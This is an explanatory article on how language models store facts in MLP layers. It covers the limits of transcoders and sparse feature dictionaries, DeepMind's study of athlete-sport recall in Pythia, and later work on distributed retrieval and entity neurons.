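# Facts memorized in MLP layers and the limits of sparse feature dictionaries

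## What are a lookup table, an MLP layer and a transcoder?

In factual recall, a language model goes from the name of an entity to something true of it, as when it completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". No rule connects the name to the sport, so training has to store the pairing in the model's weights. Much of the lookup seems to happen in the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. These are blocks of nonlinear units that alternate with attention layers in a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models.

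Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the algorithms that trained networks run, want to describe this storage in parts that a person can understand. In the most detailed study of one such lookup, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined how a Pythia model (one of a family of small open language models) gets from athletes' names to their sports, but did not find a clean mechanism. The MLP layers may therefore work as a compressed table that maps names to sports with nothing meaningful in between. Transcoders, a popular tool for making MLP layers readable, are based on the opposite assumption, that a layer's work divides into many separate pieces that a person can label, with only a few active at a time.

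### Lookup tables and hashes

A lookup table stores each entry separately, and nobody can infer one entry from the others. For example, someone who has memorized every line of a telephone directory except one still can't guess the missing number. Addition is different, because anyone who knows the procedure can work out 36 + 59 without having seen it before. Facts about which sport an athlete plays are much like directory entries. Michael Jordan and Michael Smith are no more likely to play the same sport because they share a first name.

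Real facts are less disconnected from one another once the entity is known. Google DeepMind found nine facts about Michael Jordan that its model could complete, including his sport, his league, the Chicago Bulls, the year the NBA drafted him (1984) and the film *Space Jam*. Anyone who knows he played for the Chicago Bulls can infer that he played basketball in the NBA. But the link from the two words of his name to a first fact has to be memorized.

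The mapping is also many-to-many, since each entity has many attributes and many entities share each attribute. The athlete dataset, for example, contained about 1,500 players and only three sports. A network could organize such a table by entity, with a unit for Jordan that outputs all his attributes, or by attribute, with a unit for basketball that responds to every basketball player. The second arrangement runs into a geometric obstacle, although it seems to need far fewer units. The four-name example below makes this obstacle precise.

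Hashing is one way around the obstacle. A hash function turns an input into a code that looks random, so even very similar inputs get nearly unrelated codes. It stores no data, and it processes the name of a star and an invented name in the same way. A hash table adds the data: it runs the hash function on the input, uses the code as an address and returns whatever is stored there. In an MLP, "hashing" refers only to the function. Google DeepMind points out that the full sequence of hashing and then retrieval resembles a hash table. The team reasons that even an MLP with random weights should hash tolerably well, so the facts themselves would have to be stored in the retrieval step.

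### The MLP layer

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its own output back. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one block of the model, at one position, in two steps:

x_mid = x_pre + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

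x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention heads carry information between positions, which is how anything about "Michael" reaches the position of "Jordan". The MLP layer works on one position at a time. (Pythia models run the two steps in parallel and feed x_pre to both.) In its basic form, the MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Each row of W_in belongs to one neuron. The neuron takes the dot product of that row with the input vector x and adds a bias to get a single number, its pre-activation. The nonlinear function σ then turns the pre-activation into an activation. The simplest choice of σ is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Many language models use GELU, a smoother function that behaves much the same for our purposes here. The activation scales the neuron's column of W_out, and the layer adds up all the scaled columns.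 Many recent models also multiply each activation by the output of a second, gating branch, which this formula leaves out.

An MLP layer needs the nonlinearity σ to store a table of facts. Without σ, its two matrices would reduce to a single linear map, which cannot store even a table of four names.

### Four names

The network should classify Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan as basketball players, but not "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan", which this example treats as made-up names. Suppose that the vector arriving at the MLP layer is the sum of a first-name vector (m for Michael or t for Tim) and a surname vector (j for Jordan or d for Duncan). Google DeepMind used inputs of this form in its simplified version of the athlete lookup.

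Now take any linear score s(x) = w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b a constant. Adding up the scores of the two real players gives

s(Michael Jordan) + s(Tim Duncan) = w·(m + j + t + d) + 2b

and adding up the scores of the two crossed names gives the same thing, because the same four vectors occur in it:

s(Michael Duncan) + s(Tim Jordan) = w·(m + d + t + j) + 2b

So the two sums are equal, whatever w and b are. If the score is high for both players, it has to be high for at least one of the crossed names too.

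A single ReLU unit has the same limitation, because its pre-activation is a linear score of this kind and the unit fires when that score is above zero. If it fires on Michael Jordan and on Tim Duncan, both numbers on one side of the equation are positive. At least one number on the other side must then be positive too, so the unit also fires on a name it should ignore. Raising the threshold to a higher value θ does not help, because two numbers above θ add up to more than 2θ, so the two on the other side cannot both be θ or less. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call this the parallelogram constraint in *Circuit Tracing*, where they encountered it in arithmetic. A unit for "the sum is 5" that fires on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3 must also fire on 1 + 3 or on 2 + 4.

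One unit per player solves the problem. Let "Michael" be 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and likewise for the other names. The unit ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1) is then a logical AND, because it is above zero only when both names are present. A second unit does the same for Tim Duncan, and both units write to the same "basketball" direction in the output.

| Input | Michael + Jordan − 1 | Jordan unit | Tim + Duncan − 1 | Duncan unit | Basketball |
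|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Duncan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The constraint still holds for each unit on its own (for the Jordan unit, 1 + (−1) = 0 + 0), but this causes no problem because neither unit has to cover both players. This simple method needs one unit for every entity, so it cannot work in a model that knows more entities than it has neurons in a layer.

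Hashing is the other solution. Suppose an earlier layer has replaced the four sums with four codes of length 1, all at right angles to each other. A single unit whose input weights are the Jordan code plus the Duncan code gets an input of 1 for each player and 0 for each crossed name. This makes storage by attribute possible, but only because an earlier nonlinear step removed the similarity between names that share a word.

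### The transcoder

Neurons make poor units of explanation, because most of them respond to many unrelated things. The usual account of this is superposition: the model represents more features, meaning properties of the input, than it has neurons, and it manages by letting them share. A transcoder is an attempt to undo the sharing. Dunefsky and colleagues define it as a second network that receives the same input x as the MLP layer and has to predict the layer's output:

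z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

The first line is the encoder and the second, which is linear, the decoder. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent. A latent has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it responds to x, and a decoder vector, which is what it adds to the output when it does. In form this is just another MLP layer. The differences lie in its width, with usually far more latents than the residual stream has dimensions, and in the loss that training minimizes:

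loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

The first term penalizes inaccurate output. The second adds up the activations of all the latents, which pushes most of them to zero on any one input. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the training will give up for sparsity. Nothing in the loss rewards the transcoder for computing its output the way the MLP does, or for having latents that a person could name. Researchers hope that sparsity will lead to both. Sometimes the latents are easy to interpret. In a transcoder for the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, for example, Dunefsky and colleagues found a latent that responds most directly to the tokens "owsky", "zyk", "chenko", "kowski" and a few other endings of European surnames.

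A latent applies a threshold to a linear score, so it is subject to the same parallelogram constraint as a neuron. If the input is a plain sum of name vectors, no transcoder of this kind can have one clean "basketball player" latent covering both Jordan and Duncan.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has the same encoder, decoder and penalty, but it has to rebuild its own input, a vector of activations, from a few latents. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes SAEs as "compressing intermediate activations", whereas a transcoder models what a component does. An SAE after the MLP layer might show that "basketball" is present at the position of "Jordan", but not how the layer derived it from the name. A transcoder maps the layer's input to its output, across the nonlinear step, so it offers a possible explanation. It also makes the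 connections between layers simple. A latent's direct contribution to a latent in a later layer, at the same position, is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector, and that dot product is the same for every input.

There are variants. Paulo and colleagues drop the sparsity penalty and keep only the k most active latents on each token (TopK), and they add a "skip" term, W_skip x, which lets the transcoder copy the linear part of the MLP's behaviour without spending latents on it. The larger departure is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen and colleagues. An ordinary transcoder belongs to one layer. A CLT latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one, so the reconstruction at layer ℓ sums contributions from latents at all layers up to ℓ:

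ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here a(1) holds the activations of the latents that read at layer 1, and so on. When the model builds up the same information over several layers, a CLT can represent the whole build-up with one latent. This shortens the description, but its causal structure no longer matches the model's, because the model goes through the layers one at a time.

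### Errors and scores

No transcoder reproduces its MLP layer perfectly. The error term is the difference between their outputs, e(x) = MLP(x) − TC(x), so the transcoder's output plus the error equals the MLP's output by definition. Researchers can therefore replace the MLP layer with the transcoder, add the error back, and reproduce the model's original computation exactly on a given prompt.

L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents and an L0 of 88. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model, had 30 million latents and an L0 of 235.

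The fraction of variance unexplained measures the size of the error against the natural spread of the outputs. With y for the true output, ŷ for the reconstruction and ȳ for the average output over the data, it is

FVU = mean of ‖y − ŷ‖² ÷ mean of ‖y − ȳ‖²

A perfect transcoder scores 0, and one that always outputs the average scores 1. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) uses a similar measure, normalized mean squared error, which divides by the mean of ‖y‖² instead, so a network that always outputs zero scores 1. In that paper, an SAE trained on averages over whole conversational turns scored 1.799 on single tokens, which is worse than outputting zero. Both measures average over a large body of text, and rare names barely affect the average, so a transcoder can score well while missing them almost completely.

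The remaining two scores apply to attribution graphs. An attribution graph shows, for one prompt and one output, how the input tokens, active latents and error terms contribute to each other and to the output. Error terms appear as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. To score a graph, Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that those coming into each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths from that node to the output. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influences are the entries of A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

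The completeness score is the share of incoming edges that don't start at an error node, with each edge weighted by the influence of the node that receives it. The replacement score covers whole paths, not single edges. It is the share of the influence on the output that comes from the input tokens through latents, rather than from error nodes along the way. Suppose a token affects the output through a chain of two latents, and the two latents and the output each receive 80% of their input from the previous link and 20% from an error node. Completeness is then 0.8, but replacement is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, because the errors compound. For one prompt that Ameisen and colleagues give as an illustration, a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78) but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

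Both scores also depend on how much of the graph the researcher keeps, since pruned nodes count as errors. In another of their examples, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) gives a stricter version of the scores for graphs small enough to work through by hand, in which latents count as explained only if someone has sorted them into labelled groups.

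### Three separate questions

The standard way to test whether a fact, such as Michael Jordan's sport, can be read from a model's activations is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on residual stream vectors. If the probe predicts "basketball" at the position of "Jordan", the information is there by that layer. The probe doesn't show how the information got there, and a transcoder may still fail to capture it, in which case the information passes through the error term.

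Separately, the transcoder is accurate on this fact if TC(x) is close to MLP(x) when x is the vector for Michael Jordan. The error term on that input measures how close they are. L0 doesn't measure accuracy, and the overall fraction of variance unexplained is only slightly more useful here, for the reason given above.

Matching the MLP's output accurately doesn't show that a transcoder uses the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues concede that even a CLT with zero error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function, one that would go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Testing for this requires changing something in the model, making the matching change in the replacement, and comparing the effects.

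A transcoder can match an MLP layer's outputs while computing them differently. Suppose an MLP layer spreads its small table over two hundred neurons. Each neuron responds to dozens of names, and the neurons' contributions add up to "basketball" for the two players and cancel for the crossed names. A transcoder with one Jordan latent and one Duncan latent could match the layer's output on all four names exactly, and a probe would read the sport from either the layer or the transcoder. But switching off the Jordan latent deletes Jordan's sport and leaves Duncan's untouched, while switching off any one of the neurons slightly disturbs the answers for dozens of names.

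## What did the closest study of fact lookup find?

The athlete study was published in December 2023 as *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts by Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues. The team wanted to work out, neuron by neuron, how one case of superposition operates in a real language model. Facts looked like a good case because a model always has more of them to learn, so training rewards storing them in superposition, and because the model must combine the tokens of a person's name before it can look anything up.

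Recalling athletes' sports was a task with many examples of each answer, and Pythia 2.8B was the smallest model that did it well. Each prompt began with an example, that Tiger Woods plays golf, followed by a request for another athlete's sport. Golf was not one of the three sports studied, so the example did not bias the model towards any of them. Google DeepMind started with several thousand athletes from Wikidata and kept the roughly 1,500 for whom the model put more than 50% probability on the correct sport. This filter lets in some lucky guesses. If the model guessed at random for a thousand athletes it did not know, it would get about 333 right. The 50% threshold reduces this problem but does not remove it.

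### From the full model to five MLP layers

The team worked backwards from the answer. They took one component at a time and replaced its output with the output it gives on a prompt about an athlete from another sport, changing only what it sent directly to the model's final prediction. Only a few attention heads made much difference. These heads mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name, so the sport had to be present there already. The most important was head 20 in layer 16 (L16H20), and several of the others relied on its output.

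A head that always attends to the same position acts as a linear map. The team could therefore multiply the weights of head L16H20 by the model's output weights for "baseball", "basketball" and "football" to get a linear probe without training one. When they replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with this probe, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

When applied to earlier layers, the same probe was already about 90% accurate by layer 6 of 32 (counting from 0) and improved little after layer 8. It was only slightly less accurate when the prompt contained just the athlete's name. So the model looks up the sport whenever the name appears, even when no one has asked about sports.

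Next, the team removed the attention layers from layer 2 onwards by mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over the dataset. Accuracy fell only slightly, but it collapsed when they ablated attention layer 0 or 1. Attention gathers the tokens of the name in the first two layers, and the MLP layers do nearly all of the lookup afterwards. With both simplifications, the probe scored 85% at layer 6 and up to 94% when more layers were kept.

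The team could also do without MLP layer 1, though accuracy fell by about four percentage points. For athletes with two-token names, they could hold the attention patterns fixed as well. The input to layer 2 was then the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, as in the four-name example above.

This left MLP layers 2 to 6, with about 10,000 neurons each. They take in the sum of two name vectors and produce a vector from which a linear probe can read the sport. Google DeepMind calls this the effective model. It was 86% accurate on a filtered set of athletes, and all its weights came from the pretrained Pythia model. The team chose layer 6 as the end point partly for convenience. Any layer from 4 to 15 would have worked, but the gains flatten after about layer 5, and the team believes that later MLP layers mostly amplify information about the sport that is already present.

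### Two hypotheses

Detokenization is the step in which a model combines several tokens into the concept they name. Single-step detokenization was the simplest account the team could think of that allowed neurons to be shared. In this account, many neurons each compute a logical AND on the tokens of a name and write out every fact the model has about that person. Each athlete has many such neurons and shares each one with many other athletes. A neuron that serves both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan also fires on crossed names such as Tim Jordan, as in the four-name example, and it adds some of Duncan's facts to Jordan's. But no two athletes have the same set of neurons, so the right facts add up across the set and outweigh the wrong ones.

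Every neuron in this scheme maps name tokens directly to facts. One wide MLP layer could do the whole lookup, so the five layers should work in parallel, independently of each other. The same neurons should also matter equally for everything the model can recall about an athlete.

Under the alternative, hash-and-lookup, the first few layers hash the sum of the name vectors, and later layers recognize the resulting codes and write out the attributes. If this is right, the hashing layers should process famous and invented names the same way, and a probe should not be able to detect a person's sport until lookup begins. Different facts about one person may depend on different neurons, such as one for basketball players and another for everyone who played for a Chicago team.

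The team stated both hypotheses in a strong form so that experiments could refute them, and did not expect either to be exactly true. The two were among many possible hypotheses, and Nanda and colleagues describe them as fairly idiosyncratic products of Nanda's own intuitions.

### Does each neuron go straight from name to facts?

If the five layers work in parallel, cutting the connections between them should not hurt performance. For each pair of layers, the team replaced the earlier layer's output with its average in the later layer's input and left it unchanged everywhere else. Performance dropped significantly, most when the cut connection started at MLP layer 2. The damage was clearer in the model's loss and the shift in its predicted probabilities than in its accuracy. This is normal when many components contribute to one answer, because removing one seldom changes the top prediction.

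This result is evidence against complete independence, but it doesn't rule out a slightly looser version of the hypothesis. MLP layer 2 might apply some fixed transformation to the name vectors, such as doubling the surname, and later layers might have adapted to this. Averaging layer 2's output would then hurt the later layers' performance even if layer 2 played no part in the lookup.

The next test used the nine facts about Michael Jordan mentioned earlier, which also include his shirt number (23), the state where he went to college and the year he played at the Olympics (1992). Google DeepMind ablated every neuron in the five layers, one at a time, and recorded how much the log probability of each correct answer changed. For each pair of facts, they then correlated the neurons' effects on one fact with their effects on the other. Single-step detokenization predicts a high correlation,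 because the AND on "Michael" and "Jordan" is the same for every fact. The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the draft year and the Olympics year, perhaps because both answers are years.

So even if some neurons do combine the tokens of Jordan's name, each supplies only some of the facts about him. But this evidence comes from only one athlete and from ablating one neuron at a time. Networks sometimes compensate when one part fails, which would make such measurements less clear, though the simple version of the hypothesis doesn't allow for this kind of interaction.

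The most elaborate test looked for the neurons that compute the AND. It relies on a quantity that the team calls the non-linear excess. For Michael Jordan it is

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name + Jordan) − E(Michael + other surname) + E(neither)

where E is the average activation over all names of that kind. The team combined about 100 first names with about 100 surnames, so the formula compares one real name with about 100 names that share its surname, about 100 that share its first name and about 10,000 that share neither. The excess is zero for anything linear in the two name vectors, for the same reason that the two sums in the four-name example are equal. For a logical AND it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for a logical OR it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

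A neuron can have a high excess without having computed the AND, if an earlier layer did so and the neuron only passes the result on. To tell the two cases apart, the team measured the excess before and after the neuron's GELU. A made-up example, with ReLU for simplicity, shows how this works:

| | Michael Jordan | Other + Jordan | Michael + other | Neither | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron that computes the AND, before ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
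| The same neuron, after ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron that relays an earlier AND, before ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The same neuron, after ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the increase counts as the neuron's own contribution. The team weighted each neuron's increase by its direct effect on head L16H20, then divided the sum by the total excess that reaches the probe. If single-step detokenization were true, the neurons' own ANDs should account for essentially all of that excess, but the median share was about 23%. Most of the non-linear signal that these neurons pass to the head therefore came from earlier layers, so the computation has some intermediate step.

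Google DeepMind is wary of relying on this number because the metric takes differences of differences and required many subjective choices about which neurons to count. For example, the team set negative values before the GELU to zero, although a model could use the dip in GELU below zero to build an AND. When the team tried to allow for this, the result was still far below 100%. The three tests have different weaknesses, but all give evidence against the strong form of single-step detokenization, which the team considers clearly false.

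### Do the early layers hash?

If the layers before lookup did pure hashing, a probe could not read the sport from their output, and its accuracy should jump once lookup began. The team trained a new probe on the residual stream after each layer of the effective model, on ten random splits of the names, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. Before the first of the five MLP layers, the probe got about 50% right, against 33% for guessing, presumably because some name tokens belong to very few athletes. Accuracy then rose fairly smoothly, although with a noticeable step between layers 4 and 5, so there is no clean boundary between hashing and lookup.

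The early layers also respond differently to known and unknown names. The team combined every single-token first name in the dataset with every single-token surname and found that MLP outputs were larger for the names of real athletes than for the other combinations. The difference appeared even in MLP layer 1, which plays no part in looking up the sport but does seem to help later attention heads detect that a name belongs to an athlete. A few of the other combinations must be the names of real people too, but spot checks suggested that there were too few to matter.

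One prediction did hold up. Hashing should destroy the additive structure that makes Michael Duncan resemble both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. To measure this, the team took two known athletes A and B, swapped their surnames to get the unknown names C and D, and compared the midpoints of the MLP outputs:

d = ‖MLP(A) + MLP(B) − MLP(C) − MLP(D)‖ ÷ ‖MLP(A) + MLP(B) − MLP(C′) − MLP(D′)‖

Here C′ and D′ are unrelated unknown names. A linear layer would score 0, and a score of 1 means the swapped names are no closer to the real athletes than arbitrary names are. Most of the MLP layers scored 0.6 to 0.7, with layer 2 somewhat lower. In the residual stream, which also carries the original name vectors forward, the score rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6.

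Any non-linear layer breaks additive structure to some extent, so the team repeated the measurement after randomly shuffling the MLP weights. The score dropped to between 0.2 and 0.4, so training has evidently made these layers better than random ones at separating names that share a token. The result was about the same for pairs of unknown names as for athletes, as expected of a hash function. But the probes and the output sizes show that the early layers do more than hash, and this experiment cannot show that hashing is their main function.

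### The baseball neuron and the weaker hypothesis

The computation was mostly spread out, but some single neurons were meaningful. The most striking was neuron 6045 in layer 5 (L5N6045), which tends to activate more for baseball players than for other athletes. Its ROC AUC was 89.3%, meaning it is more active for a random baseball player than for another random athlete about 89% of the time. It also affects the answer through head L16H20, raising the probability of "baseball" and lowering that of "football". Replacing the neuron's activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting the activation to zero raised the loss to 0.559.

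Such a neuron could be looking up the sport or amplifying a "baseball" signal from earlier layers, and it seems to do both. Its input weights have a cosine similarity of 0.456 with its own output weights and 0.22 with the direction that L16H20 turns into "baseball", so it is partly activated by a baseball signal that already exists. The team then removed the components of its input weights along these directions and along the one that promotes baseball over the other two sports. Its ROC AUC fell only to 83%, so it must also use other information about the athletes.

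The name "baseball neuron" is a simplification, because the neuron doesn't represent baseball in text generally. In news articles it responded to baseball and sometimes to other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia it also fired on the word "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping".

A neuron that responds to many baseball players and writes "baseball" fits the lookup stage of hash-and-lookup well. This is one reason Google DeepMind kept a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the mechanism is mostly hashing followed by lookup, but the hashing layers also carry some information about the sport, which the lookup layers strengthen. All the results above are compatible with this version, but almost any results would be, because it doesn't specify how much sport information the early layers may carry or how sharp the change to lookup should be. A smooth rise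 in probe accuracy therefore no longer refutes the hypothesis.

The team tried to distinguish lookup from the main alternative, in which early layers gradually build up a "plays baseball" signal and the baseball neuron amplifies it. If the model uses lookup, part of what drives the neuron should be specific to each player. So for each athlete, the team removed the part of the residual stream vector that lay in the space spanned by the other 1,500 or so athletes, then checked whether the neuron could still distinguish baseball players using what remained. It could, but only weakly, with a ROC AUC of about 60%, compared with 50% for chance.

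The team later noticed that this evidence for lookup was flawed, because a neuron that only amplified a shared signal could also pass the test. Suppose that every baseball player's vector is one shared "baseball" direction plus a lot of random noise. The other athletes' vectors are noisy too, so the space they span does not capture the shared direction perfectly, and removing that space leaves part of the direction for the neuron to amplify.

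### What the team concluded

Nanda and colleagues think they mostly failed to reverse-engineer the five layers. Their positive finding is that the layers produce what they call a multi-token embedding. The early layers recognize an entity spread over several tokens and write a vector for it at its last token, and a linear map can extract attributes such as the sport from that vector. An ordinary token embedding does the same for a single token, with an explicit table. The team's best guess is that the internal workings of the early MLP layers contain little more structure to find.

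This picture implies that early layers should depend mainly on nearby text. To check, the team ran Pythia on ordinary text twice, once with the full context and once with at most nine preceding tokens, and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting residual stream vectors. In the earliest layers the similarity was above 0.9, though often below 0.95, and it declined gradually up to layer 10. It was lowest for punctuation and for words such as "and" and "of". Early layers therefore specialize in local processing, but not exclusively, and the comparison doesn't show how much of this processing is entity recognition.

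The evidence comes from only one model and one kind of fact. The team extrapolates that other simple facts work similarly, which earlier research broadly supports. There were only 1,500 athletes compared with 50,000 neurons, so many different accounts of those neurons could fit the data. The team expects that even this small model stores more than 50,000 facts, in which case looking up athletes' sports is only a small part of what the neurons do. They did not train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) or transcoders. They guessed that an SAE might find features for the first name, the surname, the sport and perhaps the individual athlete, but would not explain how the weights get from one to another.

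In the comments, Roger Dearnaley proposed retraining the five layers with one athlete's sport changed, penalizing unnecessary changes, and seeing which weights move. Nanda replied that this wouldn't distinguish editing the stored fact itself from adding a new fact in another layer that cancels the old one.

The team stopped after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work. By then they suspected that the lookup might be fundamentally uninterpretable, but said they were far from being able to rule out an explanation. In a later review of the project, Nanda called the results fairly negative. He still ranked it among the studies of factual recall he trusts most, while admitting his bias, and noted that little work had built on it. He concluded that researchers should turn to other approaches, such as transcoders.

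### Is retrieval spread out in other models?

Newer studies have looked at where larger and more recent models recall facts, usually without examining individual neurons. The location seems to generalize beyond Pythia. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used patching experiments and found that early MLP and attention layers at the entity's tokens were a main site of factual recall in every language model examined.

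In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied which layers a model needs to retrieve a given fact. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". To find where the model finishes processing the entity, they copied the entity's vector from one layer into all higher layers and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still gave the answer (here, "German"). On average, this was layer 4.6 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 in Qwen.

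They then looked for layers that the entity's vector could skip. In the skipped layers, they substituted activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers were unnecessary. If it switched to "English", they had skipped too many. At each step they skipped as many layers as they could, which left a path with no more layers they could remove. In their illustration, the path for Merkel goes from the token embeddings to layer 4 and then to layer 8.

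Nearly all paths needed several layers, which agrees with the finding that the MLP layers in Pythia build on one another. The average length, including the embedding, was 5.9 in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen. The "non-contiguous" in the title fits Qwen much better than LLaMA, since 78.6% of Qwen's paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1% of LLaMA's. The average LLaMA path skipped only 0.7 layers, so it used almost every layer up to its end point.

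More surprisingly, when Hochman and colleagues let the search continue past the original end point, they found a different working path for 80.1% of the prompts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended much deeper, around layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, the researchers could join the start of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer.

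It is unclear whether the models normally use these deeper paths. They might be leftovers from training that only matter when someone interferes with the usual route. Their depth also depends on what fills the skipped layers. The average end point in LLaMA moved from layer 14 to layer 18 when the researchers used the entity's own earlier vector instead of another person's activations. The researchers also patched whole layers, including attention, so the paths do not isolate what the MLP layers contribute.

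Still, two of their findings complicate the idea that the model completes a multi-token embedding and later layers simply read it. When the researchers kept only the final vector of the shortest path and replaced everything before it with another person's activations, the model answered incorrectly for 44.5% of the prompts in LLaMA and 56.1% in Qwen. Later tokens must often pick up information about the entity before its vector is complete. The researchers also tried to get the models to spell out the entity's name from its vector at each step of the path. This worked for only 12.9% of the multi-token entities in LLaMA and 9.1% in Qwen, so a model can apparently retrieve a fact without first forming a recognizable "this is Angela Merkel" state, or at least one that this method can detect.

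Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, tested whether some neurons are used for a relation, such as "plays the sport of" or "is the CEO of", regardless of who or what the fact is about. For each of 12 relations, they ranked the MLP neurons in Llama-2 7B and 13B by how well their activations distinguished prompts about that relation from prompts about others, then set the top 3,000 to zero. By their count, which includes the outputs of all three weight matrices in each MLP layer, the 7B model has about 836,000 such neurons.

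Switching off the chosen neurons notably reduced accuracy for most relations, measured on 50 held-out facts per relation about entities that weren't used to choose the neurons. Switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference, so the chosen neurons have something to do with the relation itself. But they were mainly in the middle layers, later than the name lookup in Pythia, and some may only recognize the wording of the question, since all prompts about one relation share a template. They are better evidence of how a model selects the requested attribute than of how it stores the table of facts.

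Even so, facts of the same kind differed greatly in how much they depended on these neurons. In the 7B model, switching off just 50 neurons cut accuracy on the constellations of stars from 80% to 50%, while accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% with 50,000 switched off. The damage was also cumulative. Across the 12 relations, the model got 103 held-out facts right without the top 1,000 neurons but wrong without the top 3,000. When Liu and colleagues switched off only the other 2,000, the model got just 25 of these facts wrong. The remaining 78 had therefore depended on the top 1,000 neurons too, even though switching off those alone caused no errors on them.

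Neurons used for one kind of fact could also affect recall of another. Switching off the neurons for a person's sport hurt recall of their playing position, while switching off those for company CEOs slightly improved recall of company headquarters. Facts that appear more often in a large text corpus tended to survive better, but this result was statistically significant only for the 13B model (p = 0.03, against 0.11 for the 7B model).

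### Has anyone found a cleaner mechanism?

Clean mechanisms do exist in networks that researchers build or train for the purpose. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) shows how to construct an MLP that stores facts. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained small one-layer transformers on random facts and found that the MLP held none of them. Each subject's embedding was approximately a sum of vectors for all its attributes, and the MLP selected the requested attribute. When the researchers froze the MLP and set up suitable embeddings for a completely new set of facts, the model answered correctly without further training.

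This would make the MLP easy to understand, but each subject in these toy models is a single token with its own embedding, and training can store the facts directly in that embedding. "Michael Jordan" has no such embedding, so the model has to build one from two tokens that it also uses for other people. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that for such names the same structure might appear in intermediate layers. It would then resemble the multi-token embedding in Pythia, but we still wouldn't know how the model gets from the tokens to that embedding, which is the step Google DeepMind could not explain.

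The closest thing to a cleaner mechanism in a full-sized language model comes from *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, by Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026). They looked for "entity cells", single MLP neurons that respond to one entity, like the "grandmother cell" that neuroscientists have long debated. For each of 200 popular people, cities and countries, they ran many prompts about it and picked the neuron that was most strongly and consistently active at the last token of the entity's name. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in layers 0 to 5.

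Some of the neurons had very specific effects. When the researchers multiplied the activation of the Obama neuron by −3, a normalized score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump fell only to 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a similar test. The researchers also replaced the entity's name in a question with "X", gave X an average entity vector and switched on the neuron. For 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the real name, a correct answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they used another entity's neuron or none. The Obama neuron also ranked first for most misspellings and variants of his name, so it seems to respond to the person and not to one string of tokens.

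The two studies used different models and quite different interventions, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the Pythia results, where different neurons mattered for different facts about Michael Jordan. Multiplying an activation by −3 writes the reverse of the neuron's usual output into the residual stream, which is a far stronger disturbance than replacing the activation with an average. The injection results may also be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the strength separately for each entity. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models they tried, and they don't claim that every entity has such a neuron.

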